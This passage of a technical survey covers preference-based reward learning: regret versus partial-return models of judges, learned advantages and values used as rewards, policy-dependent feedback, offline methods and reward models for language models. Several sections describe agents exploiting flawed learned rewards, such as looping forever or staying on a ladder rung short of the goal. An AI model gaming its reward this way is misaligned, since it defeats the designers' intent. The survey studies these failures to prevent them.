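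The entry for noisy segment comparisons is consistent with Knox and colleagues' result because the two rest on different assumptions. Skalse and colleagues assume that the learner knows the discount factor and the amount of noise, and they allow comparisons between segments of different lengths. A learner can then compare a single step with an empty segment, whose return is zero, and calculate the step's reward from the log-odds. This also reveals any constant added to all the rewards.

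Almost every kind of data in the table is enough for a learner to find an optimal policy in the environment where people gave the answers. The exception is comparisons without noise, which contain too little information when outcomes depend on chance. Comparisons from a judge who makes logistic errors therefore give the learner more information than error-free comparisons.

Demonstrations work in a similar way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies demonstrators who are still learning the task. If we know only that their average performance approaches the optimum, their behaviour reveals the best action in each state but generally nothing more. With stronger assumptions about how often they choose each of the worse actions, we can estimate the rewards. Even then, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that soft-optimal behaviour determines rewards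 only up to shaping. The lecture note's rewards depend only on the state and action, which rules out redistribution.

### Advantages used as rewards

If people judge by regret but the learner assumes partial return, both apply the logistic rule to a difference between two sums over steps. People add up optimal advantages, while the learner adds up rewards. The learner can therefore fit the answers perfectly by setting its reward for each step equal to the optimal advantage. Knox and colleagues (2023) study what happens when a designer then uses these advantages as rewards to train an agent.

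If the learned advantages are exact, the agent still finds an optimal policy. No action has an optimal advantage above zero, so no policy can collect more than zero in total. An agent that always takes a best action collects exactly zero. With the advantages as rewards, the optimal value of every state is therefore zero, and

$$Q(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + \gamma \times 0 = A^*(s,a).$$

The action with the highest advantage is therefore still the best one. In the engine-replacement problem, keeping a good engine and replacing a worn one now each earn 0. Replacing a good engine earns -1.03 and keeping a worn one earns -0.23, so the owner's best policy is unchanged. The discount factor used in training no longer matters, because there is no future value to discount.

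This fits the analysis by Skalse and colleagues, because the optimal advantage is the average reward of an action after shaping with $\Phi = V^*$. This shaping also makes learning easier, because the best action in each state is then the one with the highest average immediate reward. In simulations on 100 grids, a standard algorithm learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true rewards.

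If an agent uses learned advantages as rewards, errors in them can lead it to the wrong behavior, especially if it can go round in a loop. On the grid where every step has a reward of -1, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away from it -2, so stepping away and back earns -2. If all the learned advantages are too high by 1.5, the same loop earns +1, and the agent can repeat it forever instead of going to the goal. Comparisons of equally long segments can't reveal this error, since the constant cancels. If the advantages are too low, every loop loses reward, so the agent ends the episode even when the best policy is to continue forever. An agent that takes the action with the highest learned advantage has neither problem, because a constant affects all actions equally.

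Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, with simulated judgements based on regret. They compared agents that treated the learned advantages as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the total for the most rewarding loop correctly predicted which agent would do better, and in the other two both agents were close to optimal.

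One remedy is to include segments that continue after the episode ends, with a reward of zero for every extra step. A constant then no longer cancels when one segment ends early. In tests on 30 random grids, this moved the highest learned advantage in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. Subtracting each state's highest advantage from all the advantages in that state would make the highest exactly zero, and on the 90 small grids this removed the difference between the two kinds of agent. But Knox and colleagues advise against this subtraction because it could change the optimal policies if people had judged by partial return.

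These results help explain why methods that assume partial return often work well even though people seem to judge more by regret. The assumption is still unsafe, because the learned rewards can push an agent to end an episode too early or never end it.

### Values used as rewards

The result depends on the judge subtracting the value of the start state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers judges who instead score a segment by its partial return plus the value of its end state. If these judges compare single steps from the same state and the learner assumes they score by partial return alone, the learner recovers the state values, up to a constant, and treats them as rewards.

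Marklund and colleagues give a three-state example of how badly this can go. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ and reaches an intermediate state with a reward of $-1$. From there it can move to the goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state, or it can stay and receive $-1$ again.

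With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the best policy always moves on and earns an average of about 0.19 per step. The intermediate state is almost as valuable as the goal (18.6 against 19.8, relative to the common state) because the goal is only one step away. An agent rewarded with these values can collect 18.6 per step by staying in the intermediate state, but its true reward is then -1 per step, the worst possible average. Using optimal advantages as rewards would prevent this because they penalise each decision to stay by about 1.2.

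A small error in the learned rewards can make a learner choose the wrong policy. Suppose the rewards are correct except that the intermediate state has a reward of 1 instead of -1. Staying in that state then appears to earn 1 per step, while the best policy appears to earn only 0.21. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough, mixing any fixed proportion of value into the reward leads to the worst policy.

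They expect similar failures wherever an agent can rarely revisit a rewarding goal but can easily remain just short of it. As an example, they cite a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung, which the learned reward function scored highly.

### Judges with mistaken beliefs

A person's idea of a good move also depends on how she thinks the environment works. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person who wrongly thinks that the left edge connects to the right edge may prefer a move to the left, away from the treasure. If the learner uses a regret model, knows the true layout and assumes that she does too, it will infer that she wants the robot at the left edge.

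Their alternative is to learn a reward function and the person's own state values together, and to score a segment by its "bootstrapped return":

$$u(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_n).$$

$V$ can be any function of the state, so it can reflect the person's mistaken beliefs. The learner can separate $V$ from the reward because a state's value counts only when a segment ends in that state, while reward counts at every step of the segment.

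The table shows when unlimited data lead to a reward that matches the person's goals. In the middle row, the learner knows the true transition probabilities.

| People judge by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial return | yes | not always | yes |
| Regret | if their beliefs are correct | if their beliefs are correct | if their beliefs are correct |
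| Bootstrapped return | not always | not always | yes |

The bootstrapped model never does worse than the others in this table, but its flexibility means it can require many comparisons. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through the outer walls and emerge on the other side. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger state values slowed learning further. If both segments end in the same state, the values cancel and learning is faster.

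The simulated people followed the bootstrapped model exactly. Like the SP3O score, the model has no term for the start state, but Marklund and Van Roy note that a designer could add one.

### Using the reward in another environment

Knox and colleagues' definition requires a learner to recover only the optimal policies of one environment. Reusing a learned reward in another environment requires more, because two rewards can have the same optimal policies in the first environment and different optimal policies in the second.

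Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution alone can make a learned reward useless after a change in the transition probabilities. The gamble shows why. Action values at even odds fix the average payoff at 0.5, so a win could be worth $0.5 + x$ and a loss $0.5 - x$ for any $x$. If the chance of winning falls to 0.4, the gamble is worth

$$0.4\,(0.5 + x) + 0.6\,(0.5 - x) = 0.5 - 0.2x,$$

which can be any number at all. The true payoffs correspond to $x = 10.5$ and give -1.6, but nothing in the data favours this $x$ over any other. Regret judgements have the same gap, because they depend on the rewards only through the action values. The strong form of the theorem relies on rewards that depend on the next state. With rewards that depend only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible but shaping can still cause trouble, since a change that was harmless under the old transition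 probabilities may alter the best actions under the new ones.

The advantage of regret therefore depends on what the learner needs to recover. Regret judgements always identify the optimal policies of the original environment. Comparisons of outcomes can reveal the separate payoffs, but only if they contain enough information about the size of the differences between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data leaves less ambiguity than using either alone when each leaves different things undetermined. In the safe-or-risky task, if a loss is worth -10 and the safe choice 0, a noiseless ranking of outcomes plus a preference for gambling at even odds shows that the prize is worth more than 10. But at a 40% chance of winning, gambling is better only if the prize is worth more than 15, so the learner needs another judgement at different odds.

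*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses demonstrations under several sets of transition probabilities to learn rewards that transfer. The method requires an expert whose choices are somewhat random, not fully deterministic. If several rewards still fit the data, a designer can use the framework in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* to estimate how much performance an application could lose if the learner picks the wrong one.

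### When people depart from the model

All these guarantees assume that the learner has the right model of behaviour, or one of a few specific wrong ones. Some errors in the model have little effect. For example, if an expert's choices are more or less random than the learner assumes, the transferable-rewards method learns the expert's rewards multiplied by a constant. An agent trained on these rewards then does about as well as the expert, apart from the usual estimation error.

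The way people discount can be a more serious problem. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, so someone may take €10 today over €11 tomorrow but prefer €11 in 101 days to €10 in 100. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate) shows that inverse reinforcement learning generally can't infer enough about such a person's rewards to identify the correct optimal policy.

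A fit can produce a unique answer even when the learner's model is wrong, so the error may go unnoticed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that maximum entropy methods return a well-defined reward even for behaviour that doesn't follow their model. That reward need not be the person's actual reward. The answer can also depend on which comparisons people made. Marklund and Van Roy show that when people judge by bootstrapped return, a partial-return learner can rank two actions either way, depending on how often each appears before a valuable end state.

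*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes assuming less about behaviour and collecting examples of how people act in tasks whose rewards are known. The learner can then infer directly how behaviour relates to rewards, but someone has to supply the known rewards. A simpler precaution is to use whole trajectories instead of comparing segments, which avoids the errors that come from cutting trajectories short. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this for that reason, with simulated judges that score trajectories by their total reward. However, the judge has more to watch before each answer.

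## How methods handle the dependence on the policy

A trajectory's return does not depend on the policy that produced it, but an expected return changes with the policy, and a value is defined only for a specified policy.

Every method therefore has to account for the policy. The learner has to ensure that a utility fitted to old behaviour still holds for new behaviour. If people consider what happens after what they are shown, the learner also has to assume which future they have in mind.

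### Where the policy enters a trajectory utility

Let $\omega$ be the adjustable parameters of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network. The policy's expected utility is

$$J(\omega) = \sum_\tau \Pr\nolimits_\omega(\tau)\, U(\tau),$$

and only the probabilities contain $\omega$. To improve the policy, the learner needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which a small change to $\omega$ raises expected utility fastest. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, derive it with a standard trick, which rewrites $\nabla \Pr_\omega$ as $\Pr_\omega \nabla \log \Pr_\omega$. The logarithm turns a trajectory's probability into a sum of terms for the start state, the transitions and the actions. Only the action terms depend on $\omega$, so

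$$\nabla_\omega J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \Pr_\omega}\left[U(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\omega \log \pi_\omega(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The utility acts as a fixed weight on each trajectory. In the safe-or-risky task, let the only parameter be the probability $p$ of gambling. The derivative of the log-probability is $1/p$ when the agent gambles, and playing safe contributes nothing because its utility is 0. The average is therefore

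$$0.5p \times \frac{11}{p} + 0.5p \times \frac{-10}{p} = 0.5,$$

which is the slope of the expected return, $0.5p$. Gambling more often raises the expected return, although no single trajectory's return has changed.

The transition probabilities no longer appear in the formula, so sample runs are enough to estimate the gradient. It doesn't need per-step rewards either, so it also works for non-additive utilities. The estimates are noisy for long runs because every action gets credit for the utility of the whole run.

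### Asking about current behaviour

$U$ is given in the formula, but in preference learning it is an estimate. A utility fitted to poor early runs may be badly wrong about the better runs that follow. The usual remedy, which Akrour and colleagues use, is to keep collecting comparisons of new runs as the policy changes.

Later methods store all the agent's experience and choose which segments to show. Many pick the pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree most, but these choices often do little better than random ones. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to cross a square to a goal and recorded where it went at each stage of training. Both random and disagreement-based selection mostly picked segments from places that the current policy no longer visited, so the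 answers improved the reward model in general but not in the places the policy now visited.

Hu and colleagues' method takes its queries only from segments of the ten most recent trajectories. Those trajectories also supply half of the experience used to update the action values, so that the values are most accurate where the rewards are most accurate. On six simulated locomotion tasks, the method did better than two established methods with the same number of comparisons. When Hu and colleagues instead took 20% or 50% of the queries from the full store of experience, hoping to discover better behaviour, performance fell.

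A program supplied the preferences by adding up the true rewards in each segment. People might find it harder to compare recent segments, since a policy's latest attempts can look very similar.

### Choosing rewards and policy together

Even a learner that keeps asking usually treats each batch of trajectories as given when it updates the rewards. But the new rewards will change the policy, which will change the trajectories. *PARL* includes this effect by posing a two-level problem. The inner level finds the policy parameters $\omega^*(\theta)$ that are optimal for reward parameters $\theta$. The outer level chooses $\theta$ according to the trajectories that this policy produces:

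$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\omega^*(\theta)}}\left[U_\theta(\tau)\right].$$

$U_\theta$ is now the designer's score for a trajectory. The gradient has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_\theta(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\omega^*(\theta)}(a_t \mid s_t)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta U_\theta(\tau)\right].$$

The term on the right improves the score on the current trajectories, as an ordinary update does. The term on the left measures how changing the rewards would change the policy's actions, and the usual loop leaves it out. Computing it exactly requires second derivatives of the expected return and a fully trained policy for every $\theta$. The algorithm instead uses a policy trained for a limited number of steps.

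Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method needed up to 63% fewer samples on simulated robot tasks and performed almost as well as an agent trained on the true rewards. Simulated teachers, some with built-in mistakes and short-sightedness, provided the preferences. They also prove that the algorithm approaches a point where the outer gradient is zero, if the inner problem has a unique solution and the learner can compute the gradients exactly.

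However, the objective for preferences favours policies whose trajectories are easy to compare, because it scores each pair by the log-probability that the model gives to the person's answer. Suppose the true prize in the safe-or-risky task is 9, so gambling is a bad choice. With the correct rewards, the agent always plays safe. Both trajectories in every pair are then identical, and the average log-probability is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$. If the learned prize is 11, the agent always gambles. Half of the pairs then contain a win and a loss, which the model ranks almost perfectly, and the average rises to about -0.35, so the wrong prize scores higher. The results on the robots were still good, but a designer should check that the outer objective measures good behaviour as well as predictability.

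### Learning from a fixed dataset

A learner with a fixed dataset can't collect preferences about new behaviour. It fits a reward function to a small number of comparisons, uses that function to label a larger set of trajectories, and then trains a policy that isn't tested until training is over.

*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how errors in the learned reward can mislead an algorithm that learns action values. Suppose the dataset contains the trajectories A→C→E, A→D→F and B→D→E. The algorithm can join the start of one trajectory to the end of another, and so discover the route A→D→E. This ability, called stitching, is useful when the rewards are right. But if the learned reward for the step from D to E is 3 when the true reward is 2, the stitched route can look better than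 A→C→E, which is the best route from A.

The method keeps the policy close to recorded trajectories with high returns. A decision transformer, a neural network, learns to predict each action from the situation and the return collected over the rest of the trajectory. When given a high return as input, it produces actions like those in the best recorded trajectories. Early in training, the policy mostly imitates these trajectories, and the learned action values gradually gain influence. The method also puts several reward models on the same scale and averages them.

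With preferences from crowd workers, the method averaged 82.9 on nine locomotion datasets, compared with 77.4 for the best earlier method, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. Giving the action values constant influence reduced the average to 79.6, so the gradual schedule accounts for part of the gain. On six datasets of a simulated hand using tools and other objects, the method averaged 49.1, compared with 41.3 for a decision transformer without action values. But the plain decision transformer did better on both datasets where the hand manipulated a pen, so stitching doesn't always help.

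There is also a mismatch within segments. Comparisons constrain only a segment's total score, but most algorithms then use the model to score single steps. Scores of -2 and 0 for two steps fit the comparisons just as well as -1 and -1. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, avoid this by never using single-step scores to update the policy. They fit advantages to segment comparisons, then train the policy to imitate all segments in the dataset, giving every action in a segment the same weight:

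$$w(\tau) = e^{A(\tau)/\lambda}, \qquad A(\tau) = \sum_t A(s_t,a_t).$$

These weights maximize the average advantage within a set distance of the data. A small $\lambda$ makes the policy imitate only the best segments. The method chooses $\lambda$ to reach a target effective number of segments, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. For example, with $\lambda = 1$, total advantages of 0 and -2 give weights of 1 and 0.14, so the effective number is about 1.3. On robot-arm tasks, the target is 10% of the data.

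They tested the method on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. With 500 comparisons, it succeeded in 78% of attempts, against 74% for the best earlier method and 57% for plain imitation. With 50 comparisons, its lead over the best earlier method shrank to about a percentage point. Replacing the segment weights with single-step weights reduced the success rate with 500 comparisons to between 63% and 67%, which is strong evidence that the segment weights are responsible for the gain.

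A program generated those preferences, but Taranovic and colleagues also recruited ten people, who each compared 50 pairs for two of the tasks. The method opened a door in up to 86% of attempts, compared with 77% for the best earlier method. For pressing a button, the difference was within the margin of error. The dataset suited the method because it came from four policies of different skill, so the actions within a segment tended to be similarly good. If a segment combined an excellent move with a terrible one, the method would give both the same weight.

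### Three futures at a fork

The policy also matters to a judge who looks beyond the end of a segment. Suppose a robot comes to a fork. The safe branch always pays 0. The risky branch pays 10 if the robot then acts correctly, but -10 if it makes an error, which happens with probability $p$. The risky branch is therefore worth

$$10(1-p) - 10p = 10 - 20p,$$

and is the better choice only if $p$ is below 0.5. In the safe-or-risky task, chance decided the outcome, but here the robot's own later behaviour does.

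A person sees two segments, one for each branch, each ending just after the fork. Both have a partial return of zero. If she judges by what will follow, her answer depends on whose behaviour she imagines. The table uses illustrative error rates and the logistic rule.

| Behaviour she assumes after the fork | Chance of an error | Value of the risky branch | Probability that she prefers it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
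| Optimal play | 0 | 10 | 99.995% |
| The behaviour policy | 0.6 | -2 | 12% |
| The policy she expects after training | 0.3 | 4 | 98% |

If a learner assumes the wrong row, it misinterprets her answers. For example, she may prefer the safe branch because she has watched this robot fail on the risky one. A learner that assumes she imagined optimal play will infer that even a perfect robot should avoid the risky branch.

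### Assuming optimal play

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, keep the regret model's assumption of optimal play but avoid computing optimal values. They use the soft optimality of maximum causal entropy methods, with a temperature $\alpha$ that sets the size of the bonus for unpredictability. The optimal policy then satisfies

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha},$$

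where $A^*$ is now the soft optimal advantage. Taking logarithms gives

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

The policy's own log-probabilities can therefore replace the advantages in the preference model:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_{\sigma_2} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right).$$

Training adjusts $\pi$ until this formula gives the recorded answers a high probability. Suppose the policy currently gives the two actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and those in the other segment 0.1 and 0.5. The products are 0.4 and 0.05, so with $\alpha = \gamma = 1$ the formula gives the person's answer a probability of $0.4/(0.4 + 0.05) \approx 89\%$. Training raises this probability by making the actions in the preferred segment more likely and those in the other segment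 less likely. The learner doesn't fit a reward function or values, and it doesn't need reinforcement learning.

Learning the policy directly also rules out the undetectable constant error in learned advantages, because action probabilities have to add up to 1.

The soft advantage differs slightly from the optimal advantage in the original regret model. If a state has three equally good actions, the best policy gives each a probability of one third, so each has a soft advantage of $-1.1\alpha$ instead of zero. With $\alpha = 1$, the model predicts a 75% chance that a person will prefer the only good action in one state to one of three good actions in another. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this falls to 53%. The temperature therefore affects the assumptions about people's preferences built into the model, as well as how random the agent is.

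Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited answers from a judge who follows the soft regret model, their method finds the optimal policy. With limited data, many policies fit equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has judged. To counter this, they weight the less preferred segment less heavily. On Meta-World tasks with camera images, the method matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning, trained 1.6 times as fast and used a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per segment, it outperformed the earlier methods on five of six tasks.

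Later tests of contrastive preference learning were less favourable. In the Meta-World experiments of Taranovic and colleagues, it succeeded in 68% of attempts with 500 comparisons but 43% with 50, slightly below plain imitation at 46%. The dataset's mixture of policies may have contributed to these results, since the method treats every segment as if optimal behaviour came after it.

### Feedback that depends on the learner's habits

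*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) provided early evidence that people take the learner's current behaviour into account when giving feedback. Participants were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green cells. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider from -50 (a mild shock) to 50 (praise and treats). In the first two episodes, the dog either walked straight through the green cells, took an unnecessarily long detour or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third episode, every dog took the long detour. The first step of that episode was the same in all three groups, and the table shows the feedback each group gave on it.

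| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through the green cells | 9.8 | 24 |
| Long detour | -18.3 | -23.5 |
| Best route | -10.8 | -18 |

If people had scored the step by its optimal advantage, all three groups would have given similar feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the advantage under the current policy. Suppose three actions have values of 0, 1 and 2. If the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 1 and gets praise. Once the agent nearly always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about -1 and gets criticism. Praise for a good action also fades as the agent adopts it, because its advantage over the agent's usual behaviour approaches zero.

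The experiment only partly fits this account. A dog that takes the same detour for the third time should get feedback close to zero, because it is doing no worse than usual, but it got the lowest average feedback of all. Participants apparently compared the step with the best route as well as with the dog's habits.

Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), puts the feedback $f_t$ where the utility stands in the gradient formula:

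$$\Delta\omega \propto f_t \, \nabla_\omega \log \pi_\omega(a_t \mid s_t).$$

If the feedback equals the current advantage on average, these updates lead to a policy that no small change can improve. Trainers used the algorithm to teach a real wheeled robot five behaviours. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, much faster than anyone can react, so the algorithm applied feedback to steps from a fraction of a second earlier.

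*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves a similar result for a version that spreads each piece of feedback over earlier actions. Spreading the feedback causes no systematic error because the advantages of later actions average to zero under the current policy.

### Labelling segments with their policy

When a dataset combines behaviour from several policies, judges may have had a different continuation in mind for each. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by recording which policy produced each segment. Akrour and colleagues had already used its abbreviation, PPL, for the unrelated preference-based policy learning.

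They also define regret differently. The regret of a step is

$$V^{\pi^*}(s) - Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $\pi$ is the behaviour policy and $\pi^*$ the optimal one. The original regret model has $Q^{\pi^*}$ in place of $Q^\pi$. At the fork, with a behaviour policy that errs 60% of the time, the risky branch has a regret of $10 - (-2) = 12$, and the safe branch $10 - 0 = 10$. Under the original definition, the regrets are 0 and 10, so the order is reversed.

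In an example from Cho and colleagues, an optimal policy does best by going through one state, where it scores 20, while a weaker policy does better through another, where it scores 10. Preferences between the two states therefore depend on which policy produced the segments. Without labels identifying the policy, a learner treats all the data as coming from an optimal policy and attributes the contradictory preferences to randomness in the environment. Cho and colleagues call this error likelihood mismatch.

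Regret in this form seems to require the value of every behaviour policy, but a theorem avoids that. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero if they are the same. The theorem states that

$$Q^{\pi^*}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \alpha \bar{D}(s,a),$$

where $\bar{D}$ adds up the discounted KL divergences of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$ in the states that $\pi$ visits after the action. For example, suppose one decision remains, and the behaviour policy always takes an action that the optimal policy takes 25% of the time. The divergence is then $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, so with $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, following the behaviour policy costs 1.39. Combining the theorem with the log-probability formula for the optimal advantage gives

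$$-\text{regret}(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s) - \alpha \bar{D}(s,a).$$

Removing the second term gives the score of contrastive preference learning. The term means that a preference for a segment also moves the learned policy towards what the behaviour policy did after that segment.

Running each behaviour policy forward from every step would take a lot of computation, so the algorithm uses the rest of the segment as a sample of the continuation. The labels then affect only the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which add a fixed number to each comparison. The learned policy's probabilities for the later actions appear in the comparison whether or not the labels are right, so part of any gain could come from counting later actions more heavily.

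The tests used six Meta-World tasks, with preferences from a program that estimated regret. One dataset came from policies of similar skill. The other combined data from policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time. "Dense" means that the program compared all pairs of segments, and "sparse" means that each segment appeared in one comparison. The table gives success rates averaged over the six tasks.

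| Dataset | Imitating preferred segments | Learning rewards, then values | Contrastive preference learning | Policy-labeled preference learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar policies, dense | 58% | 63% | 51% | 68% |
| Similar policies, sparse | 55% | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| Mixed policies, dense | 43% | 52% | 34% | 57% |
| Mixed policies, sparse | 44% | 58% | 40% | 66% |

The policy-labeled method beat contrastive preference learning in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset. It beat the reward-based method in only 14, and much of its higher average comes from a single task, picking an object out of a bin. It was always worse than the reward-based method at opening a door, but it used only about 6% as many parameters.

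To test how much the labels matter, Cho and colleagues removed them and assumed that each behaviour policy always takes the recorded actions. Performance dropped only slightly when the policies were similar, but substantially when they were mixed. So the labels help with mixed data, though most of the gain on similar policies comes from something else. Taranovic and colleagues tested a related variant of contrastive preference learning with a KL term and found no improvement on their own mixed dataset (67% against 68% with 500 comparisons).

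### Judging by what the agent will be able to do

A judge may not know the behaviour policy, and it isn't the policy that will eventually act on her advice. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people score actions under the policy they believe the agent will have after training:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\beta\sum_{\sigma_1}\gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t) - \beta\sum_{\sigma_2}\gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)\right),$$

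where $\beta$ sets how consistent the answers are. In one of their examples, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and may be fatal for a mediocre one. Someone who assumes perfect driving would therefore give advice that the trained car can't safely follow.

The ideal belief, on their definition, is one that leads to the best policy the training can produce. This needn't be a belief in optimal play, because the agent may have too little data or unreliable motors. If the judge's belief about the value of one action in one state is off by $\delta$, the trained policy's expected return falls short of the best achievable by at most

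$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 1 can lower the return by up to 10, because the agent may revisit the same state many times. The proof assumes single-step comparisons, noiseless answers and a policy that stores a separate action for each state. The bound doesn't cover neural networks, where a mistake about one state can also change behaviour in others.

Dandekar and colleagues tested the effect on a 7-by-7 grid with a goal and two cliff cells. The agent took a random action with some fixed probability, and a simulated judge assumed a value for this probability, which could be wrong. They then trained the agent on the judge's preferences using contrastive preference learning. The table gives the average returns.

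| Random actions the judge assumes | Agent: 0% random | Agent: 10% random | Agent: 30% random | Agent: 50% random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | -4.07 | -8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | -4.92 | -10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | -0.88 | -3.70 | -8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | -0.32 | -4.14 | -7.36 |

Three of the four agents did best when the judge assumed the correct rate of random actions. The agent with 10% random actions did best when the judge assumed none. Assuming perfect play lowered the clumsiest agent's result by only 1.1 points, whereas assuming 50% random actions lowered the perfect agent's by 4.5. On this grid, a designer who knew nothing about the agent's final skill would have done well to assume optimal play, though a task with a worse cliff could reverse that advice.

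The same researchers ran a study with simulated driving to test whether real people's beliefs matter. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster and a more cautious drive, all of them legal. After excluding people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers had 46 people in each.

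Participants who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is more likely to give the more cautious answers, by 31 percentage points. The control group did not differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

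A crash video might also make people more cautious about driving in general. To check, the researchers asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn, and GPT-4 rated the replies for safety concerns. The group that had seen the crash expressed more concern about the car, which supports the belief-based explanation but doesn't rule out a general effect.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling judges about the agent's known limitations and showing them recent, representative runs before each round of comparisons. Showing only the best runs would bias their answers. Judges would also need new runs as training continues. A judge who sees the robot at the fork fail 60% of the time is right to recommend the safe branch. If training later reduces its error rate to 10%, the risky branch is worth 8, and her earlier answer favors the worse branch. If she had compared outcomes instead,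 her answer would still be correct.

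## Scoring answers and reasoning steps in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which fits the definition of an MDP. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the transition deterministically adds that token to the text. An answer that reaches its end marker is a complete trajectory.

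Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. They fit a reward model, a neural network that gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score $r(x,y)$, by putting the two answers' scores into the logistic rule. This score is a return-based utility of a token sequence. It can reflect anything in the answer, such as a contradiction between the first and last paragraphs, without anyone having to identify the token at fault. The score is also trivially additive, because the state contains the whole text and a designer can therefore assign the full score to the last token and zero to every other token. The team that trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, did this, as Knox and colleagues describe.

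### One turn of a conversation

In a chat, the score covers a single turn. But each answer is one action in a longer trajectory, and the quality of later turns depends partly on earlier ones.

Knox and colleagues point out that the developers of ChatGPT and similar systems interpreted this score as the reward for a turn and trained the model to maximise it one turn at a time, which amounts to setting the discount factor to zero. Knox and colleagues call this choice unexplained, because rewards in a sequential task normally add up over the whole task. They propose assuming instead that people score a turn by its optimal advantage. The score then already includes the effect on later turns, so picking the answer with the highest score is optimal whatever the discount factor. This interpretation requires no change to the training code.

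Suppose someone writes that her program crashes, and the model can either guess at a fix or ask for the error message. The numbers are illustrative, with $\gamma = 1$:

| Answer | Reward for this turn | Value of the later turns | Action value | Optimal advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess at a fix | 1 | 2 | 3 | -2 |
| Ask for the error message | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If a person scores only the current turn, she prefers the guess with probability 73%, and a model trained one turn at a time on her preferences learns to guess too early. If she scores advantages instead, she prefers the question with probability 88%, and the same training produces the right behaviour.

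Ordinary training data can't show which preference model fits real annotators. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language-model training treats an answer as a single-step decision, where the preference models make the same predictions, and that comparisons of whole conversations are not yet widely used. They also cite studies in which people changed their judgements when they believed a system would learn from them, which suggests that some annotators think about future behaviour.

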